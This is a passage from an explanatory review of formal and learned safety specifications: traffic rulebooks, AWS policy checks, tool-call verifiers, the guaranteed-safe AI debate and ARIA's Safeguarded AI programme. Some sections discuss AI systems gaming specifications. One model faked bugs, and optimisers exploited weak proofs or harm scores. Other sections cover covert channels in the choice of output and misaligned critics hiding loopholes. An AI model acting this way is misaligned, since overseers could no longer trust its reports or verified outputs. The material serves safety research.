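| Wait behind | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | 0 | 0.6 m |
| Cross the line | No | 0.6 m | 0 |

No plan would satisfy a formula that joined the three rules with "and", so a rulebook compares plans two at a time. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, y breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than x does.

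If the rule against being blocked ranks above the other two, waiting is worse than both other plans. If the line and clearance rules aren't ranked against each other, the car's software may choose either remaining plan. The car crosses the line if clearance ranks higher, and squeezes past if the line rule does. Censi and colleagues got both results when they ran similar rulebooks in their planning software.

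A rule against collisions would rank highest, to stop the car from crossing into oncoming traffic. But the car would still squeeze past an oncoming car rather than wait, because the rulebook ranks being blocked as worse than passing too closely. Most people would probably rather the car waited ten seconds, so the engineer has to decide how long a car must wait before it counts as blocked.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning the clearance threshold from data, so that a car can adapt to local driving. They argue that this can't compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules rank higher. That holds for any danger that a higher rule covers. But if local drivers usually leave 40 centimetres and the car learns that threshold, squeezing past no longer breaks any rule. The car will then squeeze past however the engineer ranked the line and the clearance, and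 it may have too little room if somebody opens a door.

The ranking can also involve a choice engineers may not want to make alone. In one simulated test, a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit another vehicle at a lower speed. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit a wrong-way vehicle harder. Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations should set these priorities after public discussion.

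NuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Comparing a rulebook with people's judgments

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 driving objectives from earlier research, writes each as a formula or a quantity to minimize, and ranks them in groups. The paper tests most of these rules on 92 traffic situations in which people had compared possible routes. The ranked rules agreed with people's preferences 80.9 percent of the time. An individual typically agrees with the group's preference about 84 percent of the time, so there was little room to improve.

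Statistical models trained on these preferences scored between 78.4 and 82.3 percent. In this test, rules that researchers wrote without the data did about as well as the trained models. Adjusting the rulebook's thresholds to the data raised its score only slightly, to 81.8 percent.

Choosing a separate ranking for each situation gave about 86 percent. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because Chang and colleagues appear to have scored the rankings on the same preferences they used to choose them. But the exercise revealed a missing exception. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the original rulebook favored a sudden move away from them, while people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest the rules should take account of who caused the lack of clearance. The German motorway rule already does this for cars that cut in.

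Small changes in wording also affected the results. One rule requires the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's center to stay there, the rulebook's ranking changed in 69 comparisons and agreement fell by about 2 percentage points.

### From a company policy to a checked answer

Companies usually apply a policy to a chatbot by putting the text in its prompt, as *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) explains. The model then has to interpret the policy again for every answer. Companies can instead translate the policy into logic once, so that people can inspect the rules before the chatbot uses them.

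Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* and its other documents describe the process:

1. The customer uploads a policy, and the software breaks it into single statements.
2. The software writes variables and rules, most of them in "if … then" form. It links them to lines in the policy and scores how accurately they match the text.
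3. The customer reviews the rules, edits them and tests them on sample questions and answers.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, the software checks the answer against the rules.

AWS gives the example of an airline that accepts spelling corrections to the name on a ticket only by email and within 24 hours of purchase. One could write this as:

accepted ⇒ (by email ∧ hours since purchase ≤ 24)

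If the chatbot tells a customer that the airline will accept a correction by phone, the answer contradicts the rule. But the airline might well want to make an exception when it misspelled the name itself. If the policy doesn't mention that exception, the software will approve an answer that turns the customer away.

The check also depends on translating each conversation correctly. A perfect rule won't help if the software records a phone call as an email. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) makes this step explicit in a system that reviews confidentiality agreements. The system turns a company's policy into logical rules and a list of small questions about each agreement. A language model answers the questions, and a separate program applies the rules to its answers. A reviewer can then see whether an error came from a rule or from the model's reading of a clause.

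### Who reviews the rules

AWS leaves the review to its customers. Its *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a feature that finds out why a test failed and proposes a change to the rules, which the customer has to approve. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes another feature, which writes the tests from the same policy the rules came from. Such tests can expose a bad translation of the policy into rules, but are unlikely to expose an exception that the policy leaves out.

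AWS's main figure comes from *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. This figure is a maximum and doesn't show how many wrong answers pass. AWS later specified that it applies to "unambiguous translations" into logic, so it doesn't cover ambiguous requests, where the intent gap is often widest. It also doesn't measure whether the policy matches what the company using it wants.

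Researchers outside Amazon have studied a similar review task. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) examined policies that control who may use which data in a cloud system. They found that language models could explain these policies fluently but couldn't work out precisely what the policies allowed. In a user study, people reviewing policy changes were right 39 percent of the time on the hardest part of the task without help, and 93 percent with a tool that summarizes the requests a policy allows. The study tested access rules and the researchers' own tool, not AWS's product, but it suggests that a customer's approval is much more reliable when the customer can see what a rule permits.

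The method probably works best where a policy consists mostly of definite numbers. AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* describes how the company uses it to check proposals for electric vehicle chargers against regional regulations and technical specifications. An expert used to spend about 8 hours on each review, which explains why Amazon wanted to automate the work but is not evidence that the rules are accurate.

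### Rules for sequences of tool calls

An AI agent acts through tools, such as a program that issues refunds, and whether a call is acceptable can depend on earlier calls. Suppose a company's policy requires an agent to verify a customer's identity before giving a refund. With P meaning "at least once so far", an engineer might write:

G(refund ⇒ P verify)

This formula is too weak. An agent can verify Alice and then send a refund to Bob, since somebody's identity has been verified. The rule needs to mention the customer:

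for every customer x: G(refund(x) ⇒ P verify(x))

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each proposed tool call, before it goes ahead, against a reviewed policy, trusted information about the current state, and the history of earlier calls. A proof in Lean covers the checking procedure. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee holds only relative to the formal policy and the trusted information. A perfect checker using the first refund rule would therefore still let Bob's refund through.

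In *interwhen* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a policy and a description of the agent's task. It writes a program to check each rule and specifies when to run each program. For greater reliability, the model can first write a formal specification, then a checking program in Lean with a proof that the program matches the specification.

The proof can't detect a misreading of the policy that appears in both the specification and the program. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days and the model writes 30 working days into both, the proof can still succeed. The model may also omit a rule, in which case there is no program to run. Someone still has to compare the drafted specification with the policy.

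### What the text supplies and what data supply

| System | Source of the main requirements | Who or what wrote the formal rules | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues' traffic rules | Law, courts and lawyers | Researchers | Mostly the researchers' choice |
| Censi and colleagues' rulebooks | Law, ethics and local custom | Engineers | Engineers' choice, with some learned from data |
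| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | Earlier research on driving | Researchers | Researchers' choice, then adjusted to people's preferences |
| AWS's checks | A customer's policy | AWS's software, with customer review | The policy |
| *interwhen* | A written policy | A language model | The policy |

None of these systems took its main requirements from logs of behavior. The work on vehicles gives some support for taking requirements from the law and details from data. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) likewise proposes learning from local data to make a general rulebook more precise for one jurisdiction. But in the traffic studies, researchers chose most of the numbers by hand, and Chang and colleagues gained little from adjusting them. For chatbots and agents, a model may translate the policy, but the numbers, like the requirements, usually come from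 the policy itself.

### Changes and omissions

An approved rule can also become wrong when the policy behind it changes. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that existing systems for checking official decisions need experts to maintain their rules. AWS lets customers keep numbered versions of a policy and rerun saved tests on each one.

A rule that has become too strong is usually easier to notice than one that has become too weak. If the airline extends its deadline from 24 to 48 hours, the old rule will raise false alarms. But if it shortens the deadline to 12 hours, the old rule will approve wrong answers, and nobody may notice until a customer relies on one and complains.

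Harm that no rule mentions is even harder to detect. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a research workshop, points out that the lack of ground truth, an independent record of what was safe, limits the monitoring of systems in operation. A log of rule violations can't provide that record because it contains only what the rules cover. For example, the intersection rules by Maierhofer and colleagues leave out pedestrians and cyclists, which the researchers plan to add. If a turning car hit a cyclist, a monitor using the current rules would record no violation.

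## The dispute over whether learned specifications move the alignment problem

The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that do what people want. A formal specification could help, but nobody has managed to write one for a requirement as broad as "don't harm anyone". Learning the specification from examples seems to avoid this difficulty. People could label examples of harm, a program could infer a rule from them, and a verifier could prove that an AI system obeys the rule. Critics object that this moves the problem into the learned rule, where it might be harder to see.

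### Eight levels of safety specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight kinds of safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Safety specification | What is learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Nothing |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | The meaning of every rule |
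| 3 | Hand-written formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to state | Nothing |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some concepts | Those concepts |
| 5 | A specification made of parts that AI writes and people audit | A draft of each part |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety, which take a lot of work | Nothing |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | Left open |

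The ranking does not reflect how likely each kind of specification is to work. "Keep 20 metres from the car ahead" is at level 3, and "never do anything that a trained network classifies as harmful" is at level 4. The rule about harm covers far more, but engineers can already state and test the rule about distance.

A chatbot with a company's policy in its prompt is roughly at level 2, and AWS's checks are closer to level 5.

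### How a learned predicate carries the intent gap into a proof

A predicate is one of the basic statements in a formula, such as "the robot is in the lab". At level 4, a neural network decides when some of the predicates are true. Suppose a company builds a robot that looks after elderly people at home and hands out their pills. The company wants the rule G ¬harm, "never any harm", and gets it in four steps:

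1. People watch ten-minute recordings of robots at work and label each one as harmful or harmless.
2. A network learns from the labels to give any situation a score h between 0 and 1.
3. Engineers define "harm" as a score of at least 0.5, so the rule becomes G(h < 0.5).
4. A verifier proves that the robot never reaches a situation with a score of 0.5 or more, according to the world model.

Suppose the robot gives someone a double dose, and the person collapses three hours later. None of the recordings was long enough to show such a delayed effect, so the network learned to recognize falls and burns but not overdoses. It gives the double dose a score of 0.1. The proof is correct about the network's score, but it looks like a proof about harm only because the engineers named the score "harm".

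Ordinary predicates also depend on something outside the logic. The rule about the gap between two cars needs a sensor to measure the gap, and sensors fail. But an engineer can check a distance sensor against a tape measure, while the company can check a harm score only against people's judgments, which is where the score came from. Better judgments would help, such as those of a doctor who follows each patient for a week. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one might want to define harm by something nobody can observe directly, such as how a group of wise people would judge the outcome. Labels are fallible evidence of that judgment.

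A more careful formula around the predicate solves a different problem. Taken literally, G ¬harm would forbid most medicine, since nearly every drug occasionally hurts someone. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a plan for a British research programme, mentions limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. One could write this as:

P(harm | act) ≤ P(harm | do nothing) + δ

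Here δ is the extra risk people will tolerate. The robot could then give a drug that harms 2 percent of patients if 10 percent would be harmed without it. But the same predicate appears on both sides of the formula, so a network that can't recognize overdoses will leave them out of both probabilities.

### Whether moving the problem is progress

The best-known version of the criticism comes from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes four layers with a gap between each and the next: the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality. Hatfield-Dodds says the scheme with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Its users still have to show that the world model matches the world and that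 the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

The remark was about the world model and the verifier, but it applies even more strongly to a learned specification. Observations can show that a world model is wrong, for example when it predicts that a machine will stay below 50 degrees and the machine reaches 60. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that detects such errors and hands control to a backup system. Because the robot with the pills may do exactly what the world model predicted, this monitor can't detect a bad specification, and someone has to see the result and object to it.

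One can accept the criticism and still think the move worthwhile. A commenter on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who works on the approach and mostly agrees with the talk, argues that the guarantees restrict errors to the gaps between the world and the model and between the world and the specification. This is an advantage because when an unverified system does something bad, the cause could be anywhere. The search for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar showed the benefit, since it found none in the protocols that their developers had verified.

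However, confining errors to the specification helps only if people can find them there. An engineer can read G(d ≥ 20) and notice that 20 metres is too short for a motorway. An error in the harm score is spread over a network's weights, and nobody can find it by reading them.

Ammann also replies that most approaches to AI safety face a gap between intent and specification, and that here the specification is at least explicit. This is a good answer to someone who would simply train a model on people's approval, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, since a list of threats is explicit too. Threat modelling has a similar gap, though, because it covers only the threats that somebody thinks of.

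In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI systems to argue that it is important. The post gives some support to this objection. Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, and says that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable because language is so open-ended. Ammann argues that the approach is important because many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protect critical infrastructure.

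### The example of DNA synthesis

Much of the dispute has been about machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to produce a dangerous virus. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) mostly attacks the idea of an adequate world model. Dickson notes that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The paper also discusses the specification. To guarantee that a machine makes no harmful DNA, someone has to define "harmful", and a sequence can do harm in many ways. It might encode a virus, or be harmless until someone inserts it into a human cell. Dickson finds misinformation even harder to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

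Hatfield-Dodds raised the same example, and Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, answered in a comment on Ammann's post. Omohundro says the proposal was for a biosafety board to draw up a list of permitted sequences, not for a program to work out which sequences are safe. A gatekeeper, a small trusted program between the AI system and the machine, would check each request against the list. The verifier would then have to prove only that the machine makes nothing that isn't on the list.

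This moves the question of harm to the board, which has time and expertise and can say no. An AI system can't change the list through persuasion. The drawback is that the machine refuses every new sequence until the board has assessed it, and new sequences may be most of what a research laboratory wants.

Several other rules for the machine have come up in the debate:

| Rule | Who decides what is harmful | Main weakness |
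|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences on an approved list | A biosafety board | Refuses anything new, including useful sequences |
| Never make certain listed pathogens | Whoever draws up the list | Allows any pathogen that isn't listed |
| Refuse any virus that might be able to enter a human cell | Biologists who choose cell entry as the test | Refuses some gene therapies and misses other kinds of harm |
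| Keep the risk of harmful uses below a limit | A model of how sequences cause disease | Needs far more biology than anyone has |

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the second and fourth rules. One of Dickson's readers called the criticism uncharitable because it overlooks narrow rules like the second, but the criticism applies in full to the fourth. The third rule, from Ammann, shows how a cautious substitute for "harm" can be much easier to check than harm itself.

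Martinez Suñe also disputes Dickson's claim that advocates expect failure rates of zero. The specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the proof then only has to show that the risk stays below that limit. This correction is fair, but the specification must still define harm, whether the limit is zero or one in a million.

### Goodhart's law

A substitute can work well until a system starts searching for ways to satisfy it. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues trace it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 work. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

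Suppose only one in 1,000 of the plans a specification accepts is unacceptable to people. A system that picks an accepted plan at random will go wrong 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose the system compares many accepted plans and picks the one that uses the fewest resources, and that the unacceptable plans use fewer than the rest because they skip something people wanted. The system then goes wrong whenever it finds at least one unacceptable plan.

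| Accepted plans examined | Chance of choosing an unacceptable one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

The specification is the same in every row. A test on 3,000 ordinary plans could have correctly shown that it was about 99.9 percent accurate, but that would be of little use to someone whose planner examines 10,000. The result depends on the assumption that unacceptable plans take less work than acceptable ones. If the work involved had nothing to do with acceptability, the chance of choosing an unacceptable plan would stay at 0.1 percent however long the system searched. But shortcuts often do take less work, as when a sorting program returns an empty list instead of sorting.

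Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by requiring that a system can satisfy a safety specification completely. A system can always try to earn more reward, but a robot that only has to keep its harm score below 0.5 gains nothing by lowering it further. This helps, but the pressure returns if the robot has another goal. For example, a robot that also has to finish its round quickly may find the fastest routine that scores 0.49.

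Recent work with AI provers gives some idea of how often a search can satisfy a faulty specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals on cybersecurity, cites the 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, in which language models received formal specifications and had to write programs that provably met them. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The hand inspection of this benchmark had found about 27 percent of its specifications too weak or poorly translated. If that rate holds for the Dafny tasks, the models must have met a faulty specification in at least 9 percent of them, because the 82 percent they solved and the 27 percent with faulty specifications add up to 9 points more than 100. The models could have done this without looking for loopholes, simply by being good at satisfying the specifications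 they received.

A more direct example is from 2026, when Specula's weaker model faked six bugs, getting around the requirement that it reproduce each one. Neither study varied how hard the models searched, so they don't show how quickly the problem grows with more search.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple points out that feedback from a proof checker is harder to cheat than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A program that has memorized the answers to 100 tests will pass them, but it can't be proved correct. But if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to satisfy it. Developers who trained a model to produce proofs against that specification would reward it for writing such a program.

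A powerful system could also exploit the freedom that a correct specification leaves it. A program that sorts customers by surname can put 20 customers named Smith in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. Its choice of order can carry 61 bits of information, enough for a seven-character password. Ammann suggests proving that a solution is unique as well as correct. An untrusted system could then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has a unique, verifiable answer. The fraction is probably small, since most designs and plans have many acceptable versions. As a fallback, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice of solution can carry.

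### What learning can contribute

The case for learned specifications begins with the claim that a safety rule is easier to learn than a full account of human values. Ammann treats a typical task as a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the system has to reach a goal while avoiding certain states. A warehouse robot, for example, might have to deliver a parcel without colliding with anything. Learning where a collision becomes likely is much easier than learning everything the warehouse's owner cares about. But broader rules are harder to learn. "Avoid harming anyone" has the form of a safety rule, yet people who disagree about values will disagree about what it covers. The theoretical limits on what examples can determine also apply to narrower rules.

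People can also examine a specification before anyone uses the system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this makes democratic oversight easier, because regulators and outsiders can challenge a written assumption. Ammann contrasts specifications with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles whose effect on its behavior is unclear. Being open to inspection is the strongest argument for learning a formula instead of a reward network, but people are poor at seeing what a formula permits, as the 45 percent accuracy in the capture-the-flag study suggests. And at level 4, they can read only the logic around the learned predicates, so they could easily approve "always not harm" without knowing what the system counts as harm.

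Perhaps a learned rule doesn't have to be exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues call a condition conservative if it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. A cautious system could take only actions that every plausible rule allows, which would be safe if the right rule were among them. But this can leave the system with no permitted action. For example, recordings without ambulances fit both "stop for an ambulance" and "don't stop for an ambulance", and no action obeys both when an ambulance appears.

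Doing nothing can itself be dangerous. Nobody can make a moving car safe by switching off its controller. Ammann describes a design that deals with this by pairing an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one:

1. Engineers work out from which states the cautious controller can bring the system back to safety.
2. The advanced controller runs the system as long as it stays within those states.
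3. If a prediction shows that the system is about to leave them, the cautious controller takes over.

The verifier only has to show that the system remains recoverable over the next few steps, not that everything the advanced controller does is safe. This works well for machines whose mistakes develop gradually and whose safe states engineers can describe, but much less well for chatbots, which can't take back advice that someone has already acted on.

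Another way to avoid a hard definition is to specify the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues propose for cars. The car still needs a network to detect objects, so the world model has to include how often the network misses a pedestrian, and in what conditions. This is an improvement because engineers can measure missed pedestrians, but it works only where the harm the whole system causes can also be measured.

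The last argument is that AI can help people write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidates differ. This could help with omissions, which are the hardest faults to find by reading. A critic might point out that the pill robot's rule permits a double dose, which would be useful even if the critic had no idea whether the company wants that. However, critics may miss the same things as the model that wrote the rule. Ammann also acknowledges that the benefit of AI in this work depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. A misaligned critic could leave a loophole unmentioned, and its report would look the same as if it had found none.

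### Five questions in one

People who argue about whether learned specifications move the alignment problem are often answering different questions. It helps to ask the same five questions about two of the proposals above.

| Question | DNA machine with an approved list | Home robot with a learned harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the norm? | A biosafety board | The people who label recordings, and whoever instructs them |
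| In what vocabulary? | Exact sequences | Whatever patterns the network picks up |
| From what data? | The board's assessments of known sequences | Ten-minute recordings |
| Who checks it? | Any biologist who can read the list | Testers, who can try cases but can't read the rule |
| Under how much optimization? | Any amount, but only within the list | As much as the robot's planner applies |

Defenders who say that learning helps are usually right about the vocabulary, where it helps most. A network can recognize a person in pain, which nobody can define in terms of pixels. Learning can also turn data into a threshold that no engineer knew. Critics who say that learning moves the problem are usually right about the norm, which learning doesn't supply. Somebody decided that the labellers should look for injuries, and might have asked them to look for humiliation or loneliness as well.

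Whether a predicate is reliable can depend on whether a planner optimizes against it. Suppose the harm score catches 95 percent of the accidents that happen in homes. It would be very useful as an alarm on a robot whose planner does not use the score. But a planner that searches for the quickest routine that keeps the score below 0.5 may settle on a routine that causes the kinds of accident the score misses. Testing the alarm would therefore give little evidence about the safety of this planner, even though both use the same network.

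### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its funding as £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed-safe paper, launched it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields behind verified gatekeepers, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

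In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a phase that would have trained specialized AI systems for the work, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says £18 million moved from that phase to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also reports that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

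According to the new plan, specifications are where people's attention will be most needed. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds research on three tasks that a better prover can't do. Elicitation means helping people state goals that they may hold only tacitly or in part. In auditing, software shows people edge cases and hidden assumptions. Aggregation means combining the preferences of people who disagree about acceptable risk. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announced six teams to study how specifications can reflect social values. These are still research questions, and the plan reports no results on them.

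Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where the norm is less controversial. In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build security software and prove that it meets a specification, and for one independent "red team" to attack it. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one to attack, and one to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA says it wants a red team because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks.

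The call covers only attacks that work by sending data to a system, not those that trick its users or tamper with its hardware. A successful attack within that scope is good evidence that the proof's specification or assumptions left something out, and few people would dispute that the omission should be fixed. Ammann hopes to extend the methods to fields such as energy supply and clinical trial planning. A red team might show that a verified trial plan makes one group of patients wait longer than another, and people could still disagree about whether the specification was wrong.
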